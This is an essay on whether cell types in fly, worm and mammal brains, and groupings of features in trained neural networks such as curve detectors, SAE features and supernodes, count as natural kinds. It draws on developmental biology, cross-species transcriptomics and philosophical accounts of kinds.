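Fly neurons descend from stem cells called neuroblasts. Three things determine which selectors a newborn neuron switches on: the neuroblast's position, when in its series of divisions the neuron is born, and a signal called Notch, which is on in one of two sister neurons and off in the other. Most of the transcription factors that mark position and time disappear before the neuron matures. Treese and colleagues found that a neuron's combination of selectors is established during a brief critical period just after its birth.

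Traces of this history remain in the adult. Allen, Neville and colleagues (2025), in *A high-resolution atlas of the brain predicts lineage and birth order*, combined several data sets into an atlas of 329,466 neurons from the fly's central brain, about ten times as many as one central brain contains. They found 246 broad clusters. They used genetic labels to locate the cells of eight clusters in the brain, and each of the eight matched a hemilineage, the set of neurons that come from one neuroblast and have the same Notch setting. Finer clustering produced 4,167 subtypes.

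Within a hemilineage, neurons born early formed compact, separate groups, while those born late formed long strings of subtypes without clear boundaries. Birth order may therefore affect whether neurons look discrete. But the early-born neurons also had more RNA and more detectable genes in every data set, so measurement noise may have blurred the late-born subtypes more.

A neuron's ancestry doesn't always determine its type. Reilly and colleagues found new regulators for 24 classes of worm neuron, and these classes mostly had unrelated ancestries. The two types of tail neuron in the touch experiment come from the same mother cell and need the same two selectors, yet they use different transmitters. A neuron can acquire its combination of selectors through its lineage, but different lineages can lead to similar combinations.

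### How types split in evolution

Development explains how each animal produces its cell types, but not how those types evolved. In the account Zeng describes, new types arise when an existing type splits into two sister types. Each sister type needs its own core regulatory complex, a set of transcription factors, including terminal selectors, that together fix its identity. Some biologists define a cell type as a group of cells whose gene expression can evolve independently of other groups. By that definition, two ends of a gradient are separate types only if evolution can change one without changing the other.

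According to *Evolutionary Origins of the Oligodendrocyte Cell Type and Adaptive Myelination*, an ancestral cell that does several jobs may split into separate types when its set of regulators is duplicated. The two sets then diverge, specialise and suppress each other. This mutual suppression has much the same effect as the feedback in the equation, because a cell with slightly more of one set ends up with only that set.

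Early vertebrates duplicated their whole genome, which gave them spare copies of many transcription factors. *Whole-genome duplication shaped cell-type evolution in the vertebrate brain* compares two explanations for the sister types in vertebrate brains. Either the types had already separated and later divided the copies between them, or the copies came first and helped to separate the types. In amphioxus, a small marine relative of the vertebrates without these duplications, the factors that distinguish sister types in vertebrates are generally active in a broad range of cells, which fits the second explanation.

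A split takes time, and different properties may separate at different stages. Doyle (2022), in *Cell types as species*, notes that diverging species can differ in appearance before they stop interbreeding, or the other way round. In this grey zone, biologists who use different criteria will disagree about whether there are one or two species. Doyle suggests that cell types may have a similar grey zone. If so, some mismatches between groupings by gene expression and by shape may reflect a partial split rather than poor measurement.

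### Matching types between species

If related species inherited their cell types from a common ancestor, researchers should find the same types in each. In *Comparative cellular analysis of motor cortex in human, marmoset and mouse*, Bakken, Jorstad and colleagues (2021) sequenced cell nuclei from the motor cortex of all three species and defined 24 shared types of inhibitory neuron. They scored how well gene expression identifies members of the same type, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

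| Types | Score within a species | Score between species |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct types, such as chandelier cells | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Closely related subtypes of Sst and Sncg neurons | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Researchers can therefore recognise the closely related subtypes within one species, but they do no better than chance at matching them between species. The method for defining the shared types may have hidden some of this failure, because it first divided the combined cells too finely and then merged groups until each contained nuclei from all three species.

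Primates are more closely related to one another than to mice, and their cell types match at finer levels of the hierarchy. *Comparative single-cell transcriptomic analysis of primate brains highlights human-specific regulatory evolution* (Suresh, Crow and colleagues, 2023) compared part of the temporal lobe in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets. The 24 subclasses matched almost perfectly, though the researchers had copied the subclass labels from a human taxonomy, which makes some agreement likely. The finer divisions ranged from 103 clusters in marmosets to 151 in humans. The 594 clusters across the five species reduced to 86 groups, 57 of which included all five species. These 57 groups contained more than 80 per cent of each species' clusters, with an average of roughly 1.7 clusters per species in each group.

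Similarly, *Identification of visual cortex cell types and species differences* matched every subclass in the macaque visual cortex one-to-one with a human subclass, but only some of the finer types. The matching fails near the level at which firing, shape and gene expression stop agreeing in the mouse cortex. Chandelier cells are an exception in both comparisons, so it is unlikely that either result comes from one laboratory's methods.

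When a cell type in one species has no match in another, the type may be new, or its marker genes may have changed. Bakken and colleagues found that most of the marker genes for a subclass were enriched in only one of the three species they compared. Zeng adds that species diverged millions of years ago and the intermediate ones are extinct, so some homologies may be impossible to recover.

### Why dividing the work saves spikes

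Evolution can only preserve a split that does no harm, and some splits save resources. Suppose two retinal cells have to signal brightness $s$, which is spread evenly between −1 (dark) and 1 (bright). Each can fire at most 100 spikes in the time available, and spike counts follow a Poisson distribution. If the cells are alike, each averages $50(1+s)$ spikes. If they specialise, an ON cell averages $100s$ spikes when $s$ is positive, an OFF cell averages $-100s$ when $s$ is negative, and each is otherwise silent.

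| Pair of cells | Average spikes used | Typical error in $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Two alike | 100 | 0.10 |
| One ON, one OFF | 50 | 0.07 |

The specialised pair uses half the spikes and is more accurate, because neither cell has to keep firing at average brightness. Real retinas contain both ON and OFF cells.

In 2018 Ocko and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning, called efficient coding, to natural movies. They optimised a model retina with two types of ganglion cell and a fixed total number of spikes. One type became small, closely spaced and slow to respond, and the other large, widely spaced and fast, like the midget and parasol cells that dominate the primate retina. It takes few large, widely spaced cells to capture fast changes, because doubling the distance between cells in both directions cuts the number needed to a quarter. When the researchers prevented the model cells from having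 negative firing rates, each type also split into ON and OFF cells.

They had fixed the number of types at two and assumed that cells of the same type were copies repeated across the retina. Their result therefore explains what two types should do, but not why cells come in copies or why a mouse has about 30 types of ganglion cell.

### What makes features form families

Networks face a similar trade-off during training, and the clearest cause of feature families is symmetry in the data. In photographs, curves appear at every angle. If they were equally common and useful at each angle, rotating all the curve detectors in InceptionV1 together would leave the training loss unchanged. This symmetry makes every orientation equally worth detecting, but it would hold whether the network had one detector or ten. A family forms because another detector helps much more at a new orientation than at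 one already covered.

If the training data lack a symmetry, the network should lack the corresponding copies of its features. Photographed dogs face left about as often as right but are seldom upside down. Olah and colleagues found separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads in InceptionV1, and later units that combine the two. A stronger test would be to train the same network on randomly rotated photographs and look for detectors of upside-down dogs.

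In a biological counterpart, the fly's motion-sensing T4 and T5 neurons have only four subtypes, each tuned to one cardinal direction, though things can move across its eye in any direction. Hörmann, Schilling and colleagues (2020), in *A combinatorial code of transcription factors specifies subtypes of visual motion-sensing neurons*, found a simple, stable combination of transcription factors for each subtype. Each subtype also has its own dendrite orientation and axon target. Symmetry alone does not explain why there are four subtypes, which correspond to four combinations of factors. In a network, the number depends on how many units are available and what else they could usefully detect.

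The statistics of the training data can arrange features even when the inputs have no visible symmetry. Suppose the similarity of two weekdays in a text depends only on how far apart they are in the week, with these invented values: 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. Any such table of similarities breaks down into waves that run round the week. Apart from the part common to all seven days, the strongest are a sine and a cosine that go round once, each with an eigenvalue of 1.43, while the faster waves have eigenvalues of 0.32 and 0.25. A model that removes the common part and compresses the table into two dimensions therefore puts the days on a circle in the right order. The example shows that a language model needs no special mechanism for the week to represent the order of the days.

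A network's architecture also affects which groups form. InceptionV1 applies the same weights at every position in an image, so copies of a detector at different positions are identical by design, but it has to learn rotated copies separately. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton divided their image network, AlexNet, between two graphics processors that exchanged signals only at certain layers. In every training run, the first-layer filters on one processor became mostly sensitive to colour, and those on the other became mostly insensitive to it. The random starting weights determined only which processor got which group. In the networks trained on 20 tasks, units formed many clusters with some activation functions and almost none with others.

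The loss function determines how a network arranges its features in response to the same statistics. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar word vectors. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which had to recover each feature separately, features that tended to occur together got directions at right angles, because interference between them would increase the loss most. Features that never occurred together could take opposite directions. Two features with related meanings can therefore have similar directions under one loss and unrelated directions under another.

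### Nothing known acts as a selector

None of these causes does what *pdm3* does in a Tm2 neuron. Training adjusts each weight according to its own effect on the loss, and two curve detectors resemble each other because similar weights are useful at both orientations. Researchers know of no variable inside a trained network that members of a learned family share and that would convert one member into another if changed. Shared weights come closest, since a change to one filter in InceptionV1 changes its copies at every position. But those copies are identical by design, and the rotated curve detectors share no such filter.

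Training does include positive feedback. If a signal passes through two weights in a row, $a$ and $b$, the output is proportional to $ab$. The training step for $a$ is proportional to $b$, and the step for $b$ is proportional to $a$. A path that starts slightly stronger therefore grows faster, so small random differences can determine which unit learns which function. This resembles how a selector amplifies a small difference at a neuron's birth, but the feedback in training strengthens one path at a time and doesn't tie a unit to a group.

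The feedback also ends when training does. A neuron has to maintain its type because its proteins break down, while a network's weights don't change on their own. Further training could change one member of a family and leave the others unchanged. Suppressing a supernode such as "Dallas" doesn't test for a selector either, because it changes how active the features are on one prompt, not their weights. The equivalent of the *pdm3* experiment would be a small change to the weights that gave one feature all the properties of another, including the inputs that activate it and its effects on later layers.

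### Groups that return in a second training run

Without a selector to manipulate, researchers can look for indirect evidence of a cause by retraining from a different random start. If the same family returns, the random start did not produce it. Curve detectors appear in several vision networks, and the colour filters appeared in every run of AlexNet. But repeated runs usually share their data, architecture and loss, so researchers can't tell from recurrence which of these is responsible.

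SAEs add another source of variation. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in random seed on the same activations, then matched their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 per cent of them. SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on total feature strength agreed better across seeds than SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each input.

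The language model was identical each time, so all the disagreement came from the SAEs. SAEs from two separately trained models can differ because of the SAE training or because of the models, and the 30 per cent gives a baseline for separating the two. If SAEs of the same design, trained on the same layer of two such models, shared 28 per cent of their features, SAE training would account for nearly all the disagreement. A figure of 5 per cent would probably mean that the models themselves differ, or at least that they represent the same things in directions the matching method could not align.

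Counting shared features may also be the wrong way to compare SAEs. Two SAEs that tile the same circle at different angles would have no features in common under a strict match. A biologist who compared only the finest Sst subtypes would find human and mouse cortex just as unrelated. Researchers could instead group each SAE's features separately and check whether the groups match, then repeat the check with SAEs from a second model.

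## When a grouping counts as a natural kind

A group of features that reappears in a second SAE, and then in a second model, is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but researchers might still keep it only because it is easy to describe. Philosophers have long argued over how to tell a convenient group from a real one, mostly with examples from chemistry and biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), a natural kind is a group that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than the interests and actions of people. Zinc is a natural kind, but the group of culinary vegetables isn't, because cooks decide what belongs in it.

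Most philosophers expect a natural kind to be projectible, meaning that people can study some members and expect the others to be similar. *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks* (Khalidi, 2015) defines a description P as projectible relative to a description Q if learning that a thing is P gives people good reason to infer that it is also Q. For example, "emerald" is projectible relative to "green" but not relative to "oval".

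Anyone who knows that a sample is gold can expect it to melt at 1,337 kelvin and to have a particular density, hardness and conductivity. Knowing that something is dirt supports few such predictions, because dirt can be sand, oil or soot. These share little except being unwanted where they are, which is roughly what the word "dirt" means. Khalidi adds that projectibility comes in degrees, since groups differ in how many different inferences they support and in how reliably those inferences hold.

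### What makes a group a kind

On the strictest account, every natural kind has an essence, a property or set of properties that all and only its members have and that explains what else they have in common. The essence of gold is its atomic number, 79. Essentialists such as Brian Ellis also require sharp boundaries. Chlorine atoms have 17 protons and argon atoms have 18, and no atom has a number in between. If one kind blended gradually into another, people would have to choose the boundary themselves, so the kinds would not be natural. John Locke reasoned similarly about species in the seventeenth century. He expected gaps between real species, saw only smooth gradations, and concluded that people had drawn the boundaries they used.

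Richard Boyd developed a looser account with biological species in mind. The members of a species tend to share a cluster of properties because some mechanism keeps the properties together, but a member can lack any one of them. Boyd called such groups homeostatic property clusters, after the processes that keep conditions in the body steady. For example, almost no human grows taller than 2.5 metres, because children inherit their parents' genes and the disorders that cause extreme height often lead to an early death.

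People can make good inferences about a kind that has no essence. Suppose one thing in five belongs to a kind with five typical properties. Each property is present in 90 per cent of members and 10 per cent of other things, independently of the other properties. Only 59 per cent of members have all five, but a thing with three of them has a 90 per cent chance of having any particular one of the other two, compared with 26 per cent for a thing picked at random.

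*Natural Kindness* (Slater 2014) keeps Boyd's clusters of properties but drops the requirement that a mechanism hold each cluster together. One reason is a problem that the philosopher Carl Craver raised. Two people's liver cells depend on separate mechanisms, so the cells belong to one kind only if the mechanisms are of the same kind, and that requires an account of when two mechanisms are of the same kind. Another reason is that some groups seem to have no such mechanism. The fruit flies *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* do not interbreed, yet biologists at first thought them physically identical. The two species inherited their similarities, and nothing has yet caused them to diverge in those respects.

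Slater therefore requires only that the cluster be stable, in the sense that some of its properties reliably indicate the rest:

$$\blacksquare\Big(([\phi_1]x \Rightarrow [\phi]x)\wedge([\phi_2]x \Rightarrow [\phi]x)\wedge\dots\Big)$$

Here $[\phi]x$ means that $x$ has the cluster, $[\phi_1]$ and $[\phi_2]$ are parts of the cluster, and $\Rightarrow$ means "makes probable". The square means that all this would still hold if circumstances were different in relevant ways. A run of 50 reds on a fair roulette wheel has no such stability, since the next spin could easily be black. The stability required depends on the science. A species that natural selection is slowly splitting in two may be stable enough for medicine but not for the study of evolution.

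Khalidi also requires that some of a kind's properties cause the others. Atomic number 79, together with one of the few mass numbers that give a stable nucleus, causes the other properties of a gold atom. As a result, large numbers of such atoms have a certain colour and melting point. A yellow, shiny, malleable sample with exactly the right shade and lustre probably has the melting point of gold, but its colour does not cause its melting point. The causes need not work perfectly, so Khalidi's kinds can have fuzzy boundaries. Properties that go together only because of a rule or custom do not make a kind.

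John Dupré holds that there are many real ways to divide the same things into kinds. People call calla lilies and canna lilies "lilies", but botanists put neither in the genus *Lilium*. Dupré regards both classifications as legitimate because both follow real similarities. He does not require kinds to fit into a single hierarchy or have sharp borders.

Conventionalists go further and deny that any classification is closer to nature than any other, so a botanist's classes are no more natural than a cook's. A weaker version holds only that scientists have probably not found the natural divisions. In *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, Chakravartty (2022) argues that recent philosophers of science have moved towards conventionalism, perhaps without intending to. If a group is a kind because it helps people make inferences, then human interests are part of what makes it a kind. He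 finds that view defensible but incompatible with traditional realism about kinds. Slater's account is an obvious target for this argument, because it ties stability to the purposes of a science. Slater could reply that those purposes determine how much stability a kind needs but don't affect how stable a group is.

### What philosophers make of cell types

Biologists learn a great deal about human muscle cells by studying the same type of cell in mice. Slater (2013), in *Cell Types as Natural Kinds*, takes this as a sign that cell types are projectible even between species. He also notes that biologists can sort the same cells by developmental history, structure, function or location, much as they can sort organisms into species in several ways. His approach draws on Boyd's account of kinds as clusters of properties. According to Doyle, Slater rejects essences because the defining properties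 would have to lie within the cell, belong to all cells of that type and no others, and explain the other properties those cells share.

The terminal selectors of flies and worms come closest to meeting these requirements, because they are inside the cell and control many of its other properties. But a neuron can lose a selector for a time and recover, as the worm's touch neurons did, and it would be odd to say the neuron had no type in the meantime. A selector is therefore more like Boyd's mechanism or Khalidi's core property than an atomic number. It may also answer Craver's problem in these cases, because biologists can use the genes involved to recognise the same mechanism in two cells.

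Another option is to deny that cell types are kinds at all. Many biologists regard a species as one historical individual, with organisms as its parts. On this view, an animal that evolved on another planet would not be a tiger, however closely it resembled one, whereas gold that formed there would still be gold. Slater replies that cells of one type lack the connections in space and time that make this view plausible for species. The experiments on fly neurons support him, because changing one gene gave many neurons the shape of another type. Chemists similarly reclassify a neptunium-239 atom as plutonium when its nucleus emits an electron and one of its neutrons becomes a proton. Neurons keep more of their past than nuclei do, though, since the converted cells still showed traces of their old identity.

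Gross (2023), in *Do Single-cell Experiments Challenge the Concept of Cell Type?*, doubts that single-cell sequencing will produce the classification some biologists hope for, one that depends only on data. Researchers choose and tune their clustering methods by checking whether they recover types that biologists already accept. They also usually don't accept a new type until someone shows that its cells function differently. Classifying cells by RNA alone also assumes that RNA is what matters.

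Gross argues that measuring everything would not solve the problem, because overall similarity depends on which properties people count and how they weight them. Sorting animals by overall similarity might put males and females of one species in different groups. Similarly, a small difference in a few genes may change what a neuron does, while a large difference may reflect only its current state. This is a good argument against leaving the decision to an algorithm, but it doesn't cast doubt on the existence of cell types, since chemists also needed a theory to classify elements by atomic number rather than colour.

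Gross describes a proposal that cell types are attractors, stable states to which a cell's network of genes returns after a small disturbance. Selectors that increase their own production can create such states, which would explain why some types have gaps between them. Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, focus on the path of development instead of a steady state. They argue that this better explains the gaps between kinds, but that practical aims and values still influence which categories scientists use.

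Lubiana and Nakaya propose a less demanding definition in *Towards a pragmatic definition of cell type*. They count as a cell type any class of cells that someone has explicitly defined, that people can identify within a taxon such as a species, and that is theoretically useful. A t-type cut from the middle of a gradient could meet all these conditions. The definition would help biologists combine their data, but it does not determine whether a type is a natural kind.

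### An argument for kinds of features

The case for treating some groups of features as natural kinds can begin with a short argument:

1. A natural kind must support inferences to properties that nobody used to define it.
2. Some groups of features support such inferences.
3. Those groups of features are therefore natural kinds.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises. Khalidi claims only that projectibility is necessary for being a kind, and a group can be projectible without being one. The argument needs a stronger premise 1, that every group that supports such inferences is a kind.

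That stronger premise is false, because a group can predict properties that weren't used to define it without being a natural kind. People taller than 180 centimetres tend to have large feet, but hardly anyone would call them a natural kind. Similarly, splitting cells at an arbitrary point along a gradient of gene expression produces two groups that differ in any property that follows the gradient. The premise is plausible only if it also requires the group to support several such inferences, and those inferences to depend on where the group's border is.

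Premise 2 requires properties that are separate from the definition. Features with similar decoder directions have similar effects on later layers, but this follows mostly from the way researchers grouped them. Supernodes provide better evidence, because Birardi and Paulo changed a model's answers by amplifying features according to the supernodes' names, and the effect disappeared when they shuffled the names.

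*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes another example from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers then found units in the model that respond to both images and text. This group of units is defined by what excites them, but it also makes the mistake easy to explain and helps people predict what CLIP will do with other labelled objects.

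A critic may object that interpretability researchers group features to suit themselves. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that a network has no single correct division into parts. Biologists study the same animal as organs, cells or molecules, and none of these levels is more real than the others. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in a given research context. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, put more weight on the trained network's internal structure, which they say researchers can describe correctly or incorrectly. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it gives at each layer match the model's.

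However, that standard does not distinguish between groupings. If a researcher merges two features into a supernode, their contributions still add up to the same activation, so the explanation is just as faithful. The grouping affects faithfulness only if the researcher replaces the members with something simpler. Suppose two features are active at strengths of 3 and 1, and a simplified explanation gives both a strength of 2. If their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.9, the error is 11 per cent of the length of their combined activation. If the directions are at right angles, it is 45 per cent. The researcher can measure this error, but how much is acceptable depends on the aim.

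The objection therefore counts against a single correct grouping, but it does not imply that every grouping is arbitrary. This is close to Dupré's position on lilies. Researchers choose which questions to ask about a model, but that choice does not determine whether suppressing the Texas features changes the model's answer.

A second objection is that features are artefacts of the SAE, because the list of features changes with the SAE's random seed. The network being man-made doesn't matter here, since vitamin C from a laboratory is the same substance as vitamin C from an orange. Even when the features change, their group can stay the same, as when two SAEs divide the same circle at different angles. The objection is therefore strong against a group found in only one SAE, but much weaker against one that appears in different SAEs or that researchers can find in the activations without an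 SAE.

The word "feature" can also mislead people by blurring the distinction Williams and colleagues draw between a representation's vehicle, the part of the network that carries it, and its content, the thing in the world that it represents. "Weekday" is a conventional category because the seven-day week is a human convention, but the directions a network uses for weekdays depend on its trained weights, not on anyone's decision about how to sort them.

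There is a good case for calling a group of features a natural kind if membership in it predicts several separately measured properties, the group still appears when researchers use a different method, and those predictions get worse when researchers change which features it includes. Nobody has tried this last test on most groups of features.

### Six questions and seven groups

The evidence from brains and networks suggests six questions to ask about any group:

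1. Is there a gap between the group and its neighbours? An essentialist requires one, while Boyd, Slater and Khalidi allow fuzzy borders.
2. Do separate measurements give the same group? For features, this means an intervention on the original network or a second SAE, because measurements within one SAE share its errors.
3. Does the group recur in other animals, species or trained models?
4. Do the members share a cause? This matters most on Boyd's and Khalidi's accounts.
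5. Does membership predict something new?
6. Does the rest of the system treat the members alike? If other cells or later layers do, the group matters to the working of the brain or network as well as to researchers.

The table applies these questions to seven groups. IT neurons are the excitatory cells that span most layers of the cortex.

| Group | Gap | Measurements agree | Recurs | Shared cause | Predicts something new | Treated alike |
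|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A retinal ganglion type | Yes, for the main types | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Chandelier cells | Yes, in the cortex | Yes | Yes, across species | Probably | Yes | Unknown |
| IT neurons | Around the group, not within it | Partly | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Curve detectors | Not measured | Yes | Yes, in several models | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| The weekday circle | Between days | Yes | Yes, in several models | Probably | In some models | In some models |
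| A supernode | Not measured | On the prompts tested | Not reliably | None known | On similar prompts | Not tested |
| A cluster of decoder directions | Depends on settings | Weakly | Not tested | Perhaps the SAE | Weakly | Mostly by construction |

The retinal type has the strongest evidence for being a natural kind, because its cells respond similarly to light and are evenly spaced. The spacing also suggests that the brain treats their signals as the same kind of information from different places.

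Chandelier cells do nearly as well in the cortex. But gene expression did not separate their few sampled counterparts in the hippocampus. If larger samples gave the same result, we could infer these cells' wiring from their gene expression in the cortex but not in the hippocampus.

Curve detectors do well on the questions researchers have tested, though the evidence that they recur is anecdotal. The table gives only "Partly" for a shared cause because symmetry in photographs probably explains why the family exists, but no known mechanism inside the network controls its members.

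The weekday circle gets "In some models" twice because GPT-2 has the circle but usually fails at weekday arithmetic, which Mistral 7B can often do.

Each account of kinds depends on different answers among the six, so the answers can't simply be tallied. The columns of the next table correspond to the accounts of Boyd, Slater, Khalidi and Dupré, in that order.

| Group | Mechanism | Stability | Causal order | One of several real groupings |
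|---|---|---|---|---|
| A retinal ganglion type | Probably a kind | Kind | Probably a kind | Kind |
| Chandelier cells | Probably a kind | Kind | Probably a kind | Kind |
| IT neurons | Unclear | Kind | Unclear | Kind |
| Curve detectors | Doubtful | Probably a kind | Probably a kind | Kind |
| The weekday circle | Doubtful | Probably a kind | In some models | Kind |
| A supernode | No kind | Only for similar prompts | Doubtful | Perhaps |
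| A cluster of decoder directions | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

An essentialist would have no good reason yet to accept any of the seven groupings as a natural kind, because nobody has found a property that all and only the members of a grouping have and that explains their other properties. A conventionalist could use all seven without calling any of them natural.

Curve detectors show how Boyd's and Slater's accounts differ. After training, no mechanism in the network maintains the detectors' shared properties, which persist because nobody changes the weights, much as the two fruit flies stay alike because nothing has made them diverge. Boyd could perhaps count training as the mechanism, since it might restore a damaged detector, but then the group would lose its mechanism when training ended, even though its members had not changed. On Khalidi's account, the curve-shaped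 pattern of input weights is a reasonable candidate for the core property, because it causes the unit's responses and, through them, its effects on later layers.

A supernode falls short of being a natural kind mainly because it depends on the prompt. On Slater's account, the "Texas" supernode could still be a limited sort of kind if it were stable within a narrow science of questions about state capitals. A set of features can be useful for changing a model's answer without being a kind.

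### Blurred edges and no kind

A group can be a natural kind even if its boundaries are vague, as Boyd argues biological species are. But an algorithm can also separate out part of a continuum as a group when it isn't a natural kind. The two cases can look the same until someone changes where the boundary is drawn.

Suppose that two equally common types of cell differ in average gene expression by 3 standard deviations, and that each type sends its axons to its own target. Some cells have intermediate gene expression, so a border halfway between the averages puts 93 per cent of the cells in the right type. The two groups account for 75 per cent of the variance in target, the same percentage as when an even gradient is cut in half. Suppose the border in each case then moves so that 15 per cent of the cells change groups.

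| Data | Border in the middle | Border moved past 15 per cent of the cells |
|---|---|---|
| Two types with blurred edges | 75% | 52% |
| An even gradient | 75% | 68% |

Moving the border does much more damage when there are two types, because it puts many cells with the wrong target into one of the groups. On the gradient, the best border is simply the middle of the sampled range. If researchers extended that range from 0–1 to 0–1.5, the best border would move from 0.5 to 0.75. With two real types, a larger sample in the same proportions would not move the border.

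The IT subclass of neurons is probably a natural kind, because researchers can recognise it by gene expression in several species and predict roughly where its axons go. The t-types within it are mostly sections of a gradient, so their borders could move without much loss. A cell's position along the gradient is real information about the cell, but knowing which section it falls in adds nothing more.

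Curve detectors have a similar structure within their family. Orientation is continuous, so detectors for curves at 45 and 50 degrees are not two kinds. The members of the weekday circle, by contrast, are separate, at least in Llama 3.1 8B once researchers remove the effect of context. They form an ordered family of seven groups, and a list of unrelated groups would leave out that order.

Researchers could also test the border of a supernode by moving it. They could either remove the least typical features from "Texas" or add the most similar features from outside it, then measure how often suppressing the new set changes the model's answer, keeping the total strength of the intervention the same. If the answer changed about as often, the original border would be a matter of convenience. If the effect dropped sharply both when features were removed and when they were added, there would be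 a stronger case for calling the supernode a natural kind, at least for questions about states. For a cluster of decoder directions, researchers would also have to repeat the test with a second SAE, because a sharp border in a single SAE could result from how it was trained.
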